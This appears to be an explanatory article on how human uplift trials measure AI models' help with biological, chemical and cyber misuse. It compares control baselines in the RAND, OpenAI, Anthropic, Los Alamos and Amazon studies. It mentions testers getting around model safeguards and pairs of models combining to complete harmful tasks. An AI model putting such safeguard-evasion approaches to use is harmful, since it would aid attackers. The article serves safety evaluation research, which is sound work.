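# Red-team studies that let testers combine AI models and tools: choosing the baseline and attributing the uplift

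## What an uplift study measures and why testers are given other tools

A human uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give the model to some participants and not to others, then compare the results. The method works for ordinary tasks such as programming or legal research, but much of the interest in it comes from worries about misuse, in particular whether a model would help someone produce a biological weapon or break into a computer network. AI companies run uplift studies before they release models, and governments commission them. In misuse studies, the participants stand in for attackers and usually work on safer substitutes for the harmful task.

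A real attacker would not rely on one model when search engines, rival chatbots, programming tools and scientific software are also available, so some researchers let their participants use them too. This makes a study more realistic but its result harder to interpret. Two studies of the same model can produce different results because their participants had different tools. When participants have several tools, they may also do well with little help from the model the researchers wanted to test.

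Most of the models in these studies are large language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions, write code and draft plans. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, so the developer can monitor use, tighten safeguards or cut off access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters (the numbers that training produced), and anyone can download, modify and run it. Nobody can recall it afterwards, so an attacker can rely on having it. Either kind can power an AI agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as an AI that makes plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. An agent can run searches and operate software by itself, so it is not always easy to separate a model from the tools around it.

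### Benchmarks, red teams and trials

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts the evidence about misuse into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

Automated assessments are mostly benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about laboratory problems. Benchmarks are inexpensive to run and repeatable, but nobody uses the model during the test, so the score doesn't measure how much the model would help a person.

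A model's benchmark score can be well above or below the score of people using the model. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest, and also ran models on the problems without any human. On a molecular biology benchmark, the standalone score was 0.492, while novices using models averaged only 0.253. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211, though a few participants found questions from that exam posted online, which may have helped them.

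Red-teamers try to get a system to behave dangerously or give dangerous help. Experts can follow up a promising answer and notice problems that no fixed test covers. But red-team exercises usually lack a comparison group. If a virologist produces a sound experimental plan with a model's help, the exercise does not show how good the plan would have been without the model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure needed for reliable causal estimates.

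An uplift trial is generally a randomised controlled trial, like those used in medicine. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. Each arm has its own toolkit, which is everything its members may use, including models, search, code execution and specialised software. The treatment arm's toolkit includes the tested model, and the control arm's does not. Because assignment is random, the arms differ only by chance in skill, motivation and other traits that affect performance, so a large difference in results most likely comes from the toolkits.

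The research group Active Site ran a laboratory trial of this sort. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with minimal lab experience had eight weeks to complete a series of molecular biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could use the internet plus mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, the most demanding measure, but the AI arm had more success on 16 of 17 steps. Randomisation did not make the arms identical, and in small trials chance differences between arms can matter a good deal. The trial's paper, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), lists 12 participants with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification in the AI arm and 3 in the internet arm,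 a gap within the range of chance.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers and regulators should make such trials a standard part of safety testing. The position paper defines harmful capability uplift as the extra ability to cause harm that a user gains from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) beyond what conventional tools already allow. It criticizes existing safety tests because benchmark scores tend to rise with general capability, human raters judge a model's outputs as outside observers, and red-team exercises stop once harmful text appears, before anyone learns whether a user could act on it. It recommends at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer.

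An uplift trial can take months, and by the time it ends a newer model is often available. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and keeping human trials for spot checks and alarming cases. But the formula would also reflect the tools that control groups had in those earlier trials, and those tools go out of date too.

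### Uplift depends on the toolkit

A little notation helps here. Let K be a toolkit and Y(K) the average performance of participants who have it. Let M be the tested model. The uplift from M is then

Y(K + M) − Y(K).

The control arm's results estimate Y(K), and the treatment arm's results estimate Y(K + M). The difference can be zero or negative, so Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer.

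K appears in both terms, so readers can't interpret an uplift figure without knowing K. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues gave the example of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. Programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, so studies of Copilot measured the gain over autocomplete. The control condition is the toolkit that the control arm actually receives. It should represent the counterfactual baseline, the toolkit that the relevant attacker would have if M were unavailable. Researchers disagree about what belongs in that baseline.

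Published definitions differ on what K includes. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as conventional tools such as search engines, public documents and ordinary software. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives internet access without AI as an example of a baseline for an uplift study, but it defines marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond that posed by existing models or other technologies, which puts other AI models in K. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further conflicts, including OpenAI's occasional use of "uplift" for the improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants. It proposes that researchers state every result in a standard sentence that names the population, the type of AI access, the change in outcome, the counterfactual and the study period.

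The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 participants planned the reconstruction of a virus. The baseline was help from Kimi K3, an existing model, instead of the internet alone. The trial therefore estimates Y(K + Beam) − Y(K + Kimi K3), the gain from replacing Kimi K3 with Beam, the new model. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but warns that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. A small gap between the two models cannot establish that conclusion, because both might help a great deal and by the same amount. Establishing it requires an arm without AI or an absolute standard for a workable plan.

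The dependence on K is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose researchers test the same model M on top of three toolkits, and success means completing a set task.

| Toolkit K | Y(K) | Y(K + M) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4.0 |
| Web search and an open-weight model | 18% | 22% | 4 points | 1.2 |
| Web search and specialised software | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 2.5 |

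M is the same in every row, but its uplift is 15, 4 or 30 percentage points. In the second row, the open-weight model can already do most of what M can do. In the third, novices find the software hard to use, and M helps them use it.

Uplift also depends on the people and the task, which the notation leaves out and a study has to hold constant across its arms. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 participants. AI access raised completion of the easiest challenge by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with technical skills, though most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. A table of past studies in the position paper shows similar variation for a single model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied scores by 2.1 in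 one of the company's studies, by 1.5 in a later one on the same kind of task, and by 1.32 in a third on a different task. Anthropic did not publish the sample sizes, so chance may account for much of the spread.

### Percentage points and ratios

In the last two columns of the table of invented numbers, adding specialised software to search doubles the uplift from 15 to 30 percentage points but lowers the ratio from 4.0 to 2.5. Someone who looked only at the ratios would conclude that M matters less to people who have the software, although it produces twice as many additional successes among them.

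This happens with real data too. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, access to models raised novices' scores from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The second gain is larger in points (31 against 23), but the first is larger as a ratio (5.4 against 4.0). The trial's headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure fits a ratio of odds (successes divided by failures), and its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a gain of 12 points and a ratio of roughly three and a half.

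Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio of assisted to unassisted performance. It is easy to understand, and because it has no units, they think it allows comparison between studies that score performance differently. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cautions against direct comparison, since some studies rest on written tests and others on physical laboratory work. The ratio also has no finite value when the control arm scores zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has given people an ability they did not have before. In a small trial, however, a zero can easily occur by chance. If people without the model really succeed 10% of the time, a control arm of ten people will score zero in about 35% of trials.

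Ratios can also understate the importance of capable attackers. The same review points out that state programmes may gain relatively little from AI because they start from a high level, but a modest improvement may count for more in absolute terms when it is combined with specialist staff and advanced equipment. It is safest to publish both Y(K) and Y(K + M), so that readers can work out either the difference or the ratio.

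### How a single-model test can mislead

Suppose a developer tests M against web search alone and reports the 15 points in the first row of the invented table. If attackers already have a good open-weight model, that result overstates what M adds, because they would get most of the benefit without M. Something like this may have happened in one part of the trial by Zhang and colleagues. On a long virology task, participants scored 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it, so the models seemed to add nothing. Everyone had received the scientific paper that described the key method, and the researchers suspect that this removed the need to search the literature, where a model could have helped. Their explanation is plausible but not certain, because the task instructions were missing a section by mistake and some models refused to answer.

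A test can also understate the uplift from M. If attackers have software that M makes usable, a test with search alone misses half of the 30 points in the third row. Statisticians call this kind of dependence between tools an interaction. Other AI models can have the same effect. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that pairs of models completed some harmful test tasks far more often than either model did alone, in one case 43% of the time against about 3%. Zhang and colleagues gave their treatment group several models because an attacker could check one model's answer against another's, which researchers can't observe in a study with a single model.

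Researchers who want a realistic trial therefore have to decide which K to give the control arm and how to credit M for its part in the result when participants also used other tools. Extra models make it harder to credit M. Zhang and colleagues, Active Site and Aguirre and colleagues all tested models from several developers. Comparing people who had all of those models with people who had none estimates the effect of the whole set, but a company deciding whether to release one new model needs to know what that model would add.

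## How published studies have defined the control condition

Most published misuse trials have given the control arm internet access and tried to prevent it from using AI models. Researchers usually call this condition "internet only", but the trials differ in which parts of the internet participants could use, how closely they were supervised and whether they were offered other help. Each of these choices can change Y(K), the score that the tested model has to beat.

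### The first trials

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran one of the earliest of these studies in 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which teams, called cells, played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 cells of three people each across four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet and two cells had the internet plus a language model. RAND did not name the two models it used. The cells had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

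RAND barred every cell from using the dark web, printed material or sources in languages other than English. Public chatbots are not on this list, although anyone with an internet connection could use one in the summer of 2023, so it is unclear how RAND kept the control cells from using AI. Every cell, including those without a model, also received a two-page guide to working with an AI assistant.

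Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans on a scale from 1 to 9. The biologists judged whether a plan was scientifically workable (B), and the security experts judged whether people could carry it out (O). RAND combined the grades into a viability score, √(B × O), which gives a plan that is weak on only one side a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, grades of 9 and 1 give a viability score of 3 instead of 5.

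Cells with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for cells without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning such an attack. But their sample was only large enough to detect differences of about one point or more, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

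The treatment cells also relied on the control toolkit more than the design suggests. One of the models refused so many questions that its users went back to ordinary search. An extra cell, whose members were skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, wrote the highest-scoring plan (5.24). RAND's review of the chat logs indicated that this cell did well mainly by reading published scientific papers, which the internet-only cells could also have read. Its score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts graded the plan and it did not go through the group discussion that lowered most scores. Still, Mouton and colleagues thought differences between the people in the cells probably mattered more than access to a model.

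OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biology experts with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, OpenAI randomly gave 25 people the internet and 25 people the internet plus GPT-4. It told the internet-only controls that it would disqualify them for any use of generative AI, including ChatGPT, other companies' models and the AI features that search engines were starting to add. For the experts, organisers confiscated phones and a proctor watched the screens.

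Participants answered five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for experts and by 0.25 for students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it notes that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy.

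Experts gained more than students, but the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. Experts used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Students used the standard version, and OpenAI observed that they spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards. The larger gain among experts could come from their expertise, from the model's direct answers or from chance. OpenAI also turned off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools for security reasons, so the treatment arm lacked tools that the public had.

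The internet was a stronger baseline than OpenAI had expected. The company's researchers found that a quick search often turned up detailed instructions and troubleshooting advice. They suggested that limited access to laboratories and a lack of practical expertise were more likely to be the real obstacles.

Later in 2024, Anthropic ran a study with three groups, described in its *Claude 3 Model Card*. The control group answered harmful biological questions with access to Google, a second group used Claude 3 with its safeguards on, and a third used it with the safeguards removed. The group without safeguards was slightly more accurate than the control group and took less time. The group with safeguards showed no change on either measure. Comparing each Claude group with the control group estimates uplift, and comparing the two Claude groups estimates how much of that uplift the safeguards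 prevent.

Anthropic had set a warning threshold in advance of a more than 25% increase in accuracy over Google alone, among people below expert level. It reports that the model did not cross this threshold. The 25% could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter more than the control score. If controls scored 20%, crossing the threshold would require a score above 45% under the first reading and above 25% under the second.

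### A planning trial and a laboratory trial in 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, surveyed seven AI developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. It entered "None" for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then about a year and a half old.

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control groups had "basic internet resources", a phrase that Anthropic's account does not explain. The treatment groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed, a mode that lets the model reason for longer, and a research tool that gathers and combines sources. The trial therefore measured the combined uplift from the model and these features.

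Controls scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expressed the results as ratios to the control score, 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. In its threat analysis, it had set the acceptable limit at 2.8 and the level of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4 was under the limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

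These ratios depend heavily on the control group. If controls had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, Opus 4's score of 63% would have put it exactly at the limit of 2.8. That difference is small next to the ±13 points that Anthropic reports around the control average. With controls at 25%, no model could have reached a ratio of 5, because a perfect score is only four times as high. A slightly better or worse control toolkit could therefore change how safe a model appears, even if people wrote the same plans with it.

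Both Anthropic trials and the two before them tested what people could write down, whereas Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested what they could do by hand. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. This common procedure poses little danger. Five could use any non-AI source on the internet, including scientific papers, suppliers' instructions and blogs. The other five also had o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and the researchers encouraged them to use it in its "deep research" mode.

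The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more. One of the five controls and three of the five people with o1 finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, three controls and four people with o1 had finished. A chemical test confirmed the protein in samples from two controls and three people with o1. The researchers described the study as a pilot and did not claim a statistically significant result.

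In the study by Romero-Severson and colleagues, a biologist in the room offered help when participants got stuck, so that everyone would get through as much of the procedure as possible. Controls therefore had the internet plus expert help that a lone attacker would not have. The researchers acknowledge that this help makes the controls' success hard to interpret, and they recommend that future studies use tasks that almost nobody in the control arm can complete. If 60% of controls succeed, uplift cannot exceed 40 percentage points, however good the model is.

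### Amazon's three-group study

Amazon ran the largest study of this kind and set an explicit rule for what counts as uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased frontier model on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams". Each team was apparently one person, since the paper also calls them 527 participants. The group sizes in the results table add up to 531, and the paper does not explain the difference.

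The participants were meant to resemble attackers with a little relevant education. In the chemical, biological and radiological areas, they had taken at least one college-level course in the field but had not finished a degree in it. The nuclear area had no minimum. Amazon reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's advice and that people with more expertise could already plan an attack, so it excluded both groups. Everyone within an area worked on the same scenario, with a fixed objective and budget, and filled in a structured plan.

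Amazon divided the participants in each area into three groups of roughly 35 to 50:

- The crossover group planned without the model on the first day and revised the same plans with the model on the second.
- The control-only group planned without the model on the first day and then left.
- The treatment-only group planned with the model on the first day and then left.

Amazon estimated two kinds of uplift. "Generative uplift" is the model's effect on creating a plan from scratch. To estimate it, Amazon compared the treatment-only group with everyone who had planned without the model on the first day. "Revisionist uplift" is the model's effect on improving an existing plan. For this, Amazon compared the crossover group's first-day and second-day plans.

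In the comparison for revision, no group spent the four hours of the second day revising a plan without the model. People might improve a plan with four more hours of ordinary searching, and the measured uplift would include that improvement. A fourth group that revised with search alone would have separated the effect of the extra time from the effect of the model. The comparison for new plans does not have this problem, because both sides had a single six-hour day.

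Amazon recruited 67 experts to grade the plans without knowing which authors had used the model. Facilitators helped keep the grading blind by removing giveaways such as "the LLM told me" from the text. At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan. Technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales, and both kinds of expert estimated the probability that stages of the plan, and the plan as a whole, would succeed. When graders disagreed widely, Amazon added another.

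For the model to provide "material uplift" in an area, at least one of these measures had to meet two conditions:

1. The difference between the groups had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, after a correction for the number of measures tested.
2. The gain had to be at least 10% of the scale, which means one point on an 11-point scale or 10 percentage points on a probability.

The measure had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised plans. The second condition prevents a real but trivial difference from triggering an alarm in a large study. The gain of 0.88 points among OpenAI's experts was 9.8% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale, so it would have fallen just short of the 10% threshold even if it had been significant. But a fixed threshold can also exclude changes that matter. If a model raised the estimated chance of mass casualties from 1% to 9%, the chance would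 be nine times as high, but the increase of 8 percentage points would still fail the test.

Only the radiological area passed the threshold, and the paper's summary describes it as "slightly above". The written results emphasise the technical quality of new plans, although the rule also required a gain in revised plans. In the chemical area, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans but produced no technical uplift. Amazon found no material uplift in the biological or nuclear areas. In at least one area, the results for new and revised plans were significant in opposite directions, so testing only one kind could have been misleading.

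The study also shows how much a control group can change a conclusion. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert level or better in 19% of cases in the biological area and 69% in the chemical area. All four areas exceeded Amazon's 10% threshold, so an evaluator who looked only at the model's answers would have flagged all of them. The comparison with people who had a search engine confirmed material uplift in only one area. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its content filters, and it reports that the revised model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

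However, the control condition did not fully match Amazon's definition. Gupta and colleagues define material uplift as the gain over "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search, open literature and community forums. Their controls had internet access through "a traditional search engine". A search engine leads to plenty of literature and forums, so the main omission is AI. Free chatbots and open-weight models are also publicly available tools, and the paper's comparison of company safety policies quotes a Meta baseline that includes existing AI.

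This matters most for the radiological result, which may overstate what the new model adds to public tools. It is less of a concern for the findings of no material uplift, unless the model works unusually well alongside a chatbot. According to the paper, the group without the model "instead" had a search engine, so it is also unclear whether the group with the model could search. If it couldn't, Amazon measured the effect of replacing search with the model, although its definition calls for the effect of adding the model to search.

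The six studies compare as follows.

| Study | What controls could use | What the treatment arm added | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (Mouton and colleagues) | Internet, in English, without the dark web; no print sources | One of two unnamed 2023 models | 12 main cells of three people, plus 3 extra cells | Viability of 3.30 with a model and 3.52 without, out of 9 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Internet without generative AI, including AI search features | GPT-4 | 100 people | Accuracy up 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, out of 10; not significant |
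| Anthropic, Claude 3 | Google | Claude 3, with or without safeguards | 30 people, according to Gupta and colleagues | Minor gain without safeguards, none with them |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | "Basic internet resources" | Claude without safeguards, plus research tools | 8 to 10 people per group | 63% with Opus 4 and 25% without |
| Los Alamos (Romero-Severson and colleagues) | Internet without AI; expert help when stuck | o1 | 10 people | 4 of 5 finished with o1 and 3 of 5 without |
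| Amazon (Gupta and colleagues) | Traditional search engine | An unreleased model | 527 people | Material uplift in the radiological area only |

### "Internet only" is not one condition

Two 2026 trials of several models at once, one by Active Site and one by Zhang and colleagues, also used internet-only controls. The label now covers studies run over about three years, during which the internet changed a great deal. When OpenAI banned AI search features in its study, Google's version was still an experiment that users had to switch on, but Google now places AI-written answers above many ordinary search results. A participant who has promised not to use a chatbot can therefore read a language model's answer in search results without breaking the promise, and may not notice that a model wrote it.

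Contamination occurs when people in the control arm receive some of the treatment. A rule against chatbots is not enough to prevent it, because search engines can also show AI answers. Researchers have to supply a search engine without AI answers, or block the answers on the page, and then check that the block works. Amazon's phrase "a traditional search engine" suggests that the company considered this problem, but its paper does not explain how it kept AI answers out.

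The effect on a result is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let U be the true uplift. Suppose that a share c of the control arm gets as much help from AI as the treatment arm does, and that a share d of the treatment arm never uses the model. The control average rises by cU and the treatment average falls by dU, so the study measures

(1 − c − d) × U.

Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model and 50% succeed with it, so U is 30 points. If c is 0.2 and d is 0.1, 26% of the control arm and 47% of the treatment arm succeed. The measured uplift is then 21 points, and the ratio of the success rates drops from 2.5 to 1.8. The actual underestimate may be smaller, because a short AI answer on a search page probably helps less than a long conversation with a chatbot. But the error makes the model look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error in a safety test.

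Neither c nor d is likely to be zero. OpenAI recorded that some people in its treatment arm never sent the model a message. Some controls had more opportunity to break the rules than others. OpenAI supervised the experts most closely, and very few of them used language models regularly. It supervised the students less closely, although about half of them used language models every day and so were more likely to use a chatbot out of habit. Undetected AI use among student controls could partly explain the small uplift that OpenAI measured in students, though the model's refusals are at least as plausible an explanation. OpenAI, Los Alamos and Amazon do not report how many controls, if any, used AI against the rules.

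An AI answer in a search result contaminates the control condition if the study aims to measure what AI as a whole adds to the older internet, so researchers should remove it. They should leave it in if the control condition is meant to represent what an attacker has today.

Community forums raise a similar difficulty. Amazon lists them among public tools, and a real attacker could post a question and wait for a knowledgeable reply. Participants in misuse studies often can't, because their questions might reveal sensitive material. OpenAI's confidentiality training stressed that participants should not post information on websites, which in effect made forums read-only. People with GPT-4 could ask it follow-up questions, while controls could only read answers to other people's questions. Part of a measured uplift may therefore come from being able to ask questions. At Los Alamos, both arms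 could ask experts, which would tend to shrink the uplift from o1.

Studies also differ in how much time they give participants. RAND's cells could spend up to 80 hours per person reading papers, while OpenAI's participants had five hours for five tasks and Amazon's had one six-hour day to write a plan. A search engine helps more when people have weeks to read what it finds. A model that mostly saves time will look more useful in a short study than in a long one, even if both studies describe their controls the same way.

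### What the STREAM standard asks reports to disclose

Readers can allow for these differences only if researchers describe them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", which covers tests of whether AI models could help with chemical or biological weapons. It grades only the reporting, so that outsiders can judge for themselves how rigorous a test was.

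The first version of the standard has 28 criteria, all written for benchmarks. Under these criteria, developers should explain which threat a test relates to, what result would cause concern, which version of the model they tested and which safeguards were active. If a report compares the model with people, it should describe how the developer recruited them and got their best performance, how they performed, and how their test differed from the model's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the standard, and found that each included useful details missing from the other two.

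Uplift studies have only provisional guidance, in an appendix based partly on interviews. It asks evaluators to disclose:

- what training in AI tools they gave participants, and how much experience participants already had
- which AI models the treatment group could use
- whether the models had safeguards switched on
- whether the group had any additional tools or supporting software

The guidance suggests that evaluators document notable cases of contamination and discuss how these may have affected the results. It also recommends care with training. If only the treatment group receives lessons in using AI, those lessons may also teach some biology or chemistry, and the researchers will mistake the effect of the lessons for the effect of the model. Training both groups avoids this. RAND took a similar approach by giving every cell the same guide, though this may have reminded the control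 cells that chatbots existed.

OpenAI's account of its GPT-4 study, published before the standard, covers most of this list. It gives the model version, the training, the difference in safeguards between experts and students, and the tools that OpenAI turned off. RAND withheld the names of its models because it did not want readers to draw conclusions about particular products. That is understandable in a study of language models in general, but it prevents anyone from applying the result to a specific model. McCaslin and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude 4 trial could be very informative, but that its value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method.

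The items in the list above mostly concern the treatment group. To interpret an uplift figure, a reader needs the same detail about the control group: which search engine it used, whether AI answers appeared in the results, which sites were off limits, whether people could post questions, who was available to help and how many people broke the rules. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some test details could help an attacker. They recommend giving those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishing a statement from that body in the report. Few facts about a control group's web access would be sensitive enough to require this.

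## The counterfactual baseline: which tools the comparison group should have

Internet-only controls show what a model adds for people who have no AI. Few attackers in 2026 would lack AI, so some researchers and companies compare a new model with existing AI. Others prefer a fixed baseline from before AI could help much with dangerous tasks.

### Five candidates

The table defines five possible baselines for a study of a model M.

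| Baseline | What the control arm has | Question | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | Today's internet, with language models and AI-written search answers blocked | How much does M help someone who has no AI? | Screening M for dangerous capabilities |
| Dated toolkit | Only the tools that existed at a fixed date, including any AI of that time | How far does M take people beyond what was possible then? | Choosing the safeguards for a given level of capability |
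| Best open-weight models | Today's internet and the open-weight models that do best on the task | How much does M add to AI that nobody can withdraw? | Publishing M's parameters, or deciding how closely to guard them |
| Everything obtainable | Open-weight models, rival closed models and any other tools the attacker could get | What would attackers gain if M came out today? | Releasing M or holding it back |
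| Previous model | Today's internet and the developer's last model | What has changed since the last version? | Checking whether an earlier safety assessment still holds |

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) uses a simpler division into "pre-AI" baselines, which leave out modern AI systems, and "post-AI" baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. Its example of a pre-AI baseline is the technology of 2023, although OpenAI released GPT-4 in March of that year. This may matter little in practice, since the RAND and OpenAI trials found no clear benefit from the models of that period.

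A dated baseline is easy to define but hard to reproduce, because researchers can't give participants the internet of 2023. Search engines filter results by date only roughly, and companies have retired many of the closed models that people used then. Researchers can instead use today's internet and block AI, but then the control arm has newer scientific papers than people had in 2023 and lacks the chatbots they did have.

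Researchers need a rule for choosing the best open-weight model for the baseline. Performance on the task itself is a better guide than general benchmarks, because the model that leads those benchmarks may do badly in biology if its developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Researchers should also remove the model's safeguards, because an attacker who has the parameters can remove them with further training.

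Attackers differ in which tools they can obtain. A state programme can buy specialised software and might steal a closed model, while a lone novice may have only free chatbots that refuse dangerous requests. If trial participants cannot get past a rival model's refusals, they represent attackers who can't either, and the study will overstate how much M helps more skilled attackers.

The previous model is usually the easiest comparison to run, because the developer has full access to it and may already have test results. But it matches what attackers would otherwise have only if it stays available after M comes out. This comparison, like the Beam trial, cannot show whether both models help a great deal.

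### A release matters only for what it changes

The argument for a current baseline is that it measures what the developer's decision would change. A developer tests a model to decide whether to release it and how strongly to protect it. If the developer holds the model back, attackers can still use every other model on the market, so the uplift that matters is the gain over those models. If that gain is close to zero, holding the model back deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody.

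Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examine this reasoning in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. They find it intuitive but argue that it depends on conditions that may not hold. When a developer weakens its safeguards to match a rival that has released a dangerous model, the risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about the model and could switch easily. They also think it unlikely that a second model would add nothing, citing the experiments by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on pairs of models.

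To test for gains from combining models, researchers can give the control arm the rival model and the treatment arm both models. The measured uplift then includes any benefit from using the two together. But this design does not show whether participants would have known about the rival model or switched to it on their own, because everyone in the control arm receives it ready to use.

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack. Twenty know about a capable open-weight model and succeed 30% of the time, while the other 80 use ordinary search and succeed 10% of the time, for a total of 14 successes. A famous company then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, all 100 people use it, and 30 succeed. The release more than doubled the number of successful attacks, but a trial that gave every control participant the open-weight model would measure zero uplift.

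The right control condition in this example is the mix of toolkits that attackers would use, which has an average success rate of 14%. Researchers rarely know this mix, but they can test each toolkit separately and show how the uplift changes under different assumptions about how many attackers have each toolkit.

Even with the right mix, a trial measures how likely each attempt is to succeed, not how many attempts there will be. A well-known, easy-to-use model may lead more people to try. The case for a current baseline is even weaker for harms that need no attacker. Williams and colleagues point out that a model that gives bad health advice does more harm as more people use it, whatever its competitors do.

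Developers also need to know what their rivals' models can do and how well protected they are. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have this information. A company may exaggerate its model's performance in public reports or use tests that others can't compare with their own, and companies keep some safeguards secret. Even with full access to its own model, Anthropic could not be sure whether Claude Opus 4 needed stricter safeguards. A company under commercial pressure may overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards, and either mistake would favour relaxing the company's own safeguards. Testers can replace some of this guesswork with measurement by including the rival model in the trial, although they still see its safeguards only from outside.

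### Small increments add up

Supporters of a dated baseline focus on total risk. The number of successful attacks depends on everything attackers have, and a society can tolerate only so many. Several releases that each add a little risk can push the total past that limit, even if no single release looks important.

Suppose 10% of people can complete a task with the tools available at some starting date. Five releases follow, each adding 4 percentage points to the best result so far. Developers have agreed to apply strict safeguards to any model that adds at least 5 points.

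| Release | Success rate | Gain over the previous release | Gain over the starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |
| 4 | 26% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 5 | 30% | 4 points | 20 points |

If developers measure each model's gain against the previous release, no model reaches the threshold, even though the success rate triples from 10% to 30%. Measuring from the starting date instead means strict safeguards apply from release 2 onwards.

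This result holds whether the five models come from one company or from five. In general, n releases that each stay just below a threshold of t points can together add almost n × t points. Whether any release exceeds the threshold also depends on how developers divide up their progress. If they added 20 points in two equal releases, both would exceed the threshold, but if they added the same 20 points in ten equal releases, none would come close.

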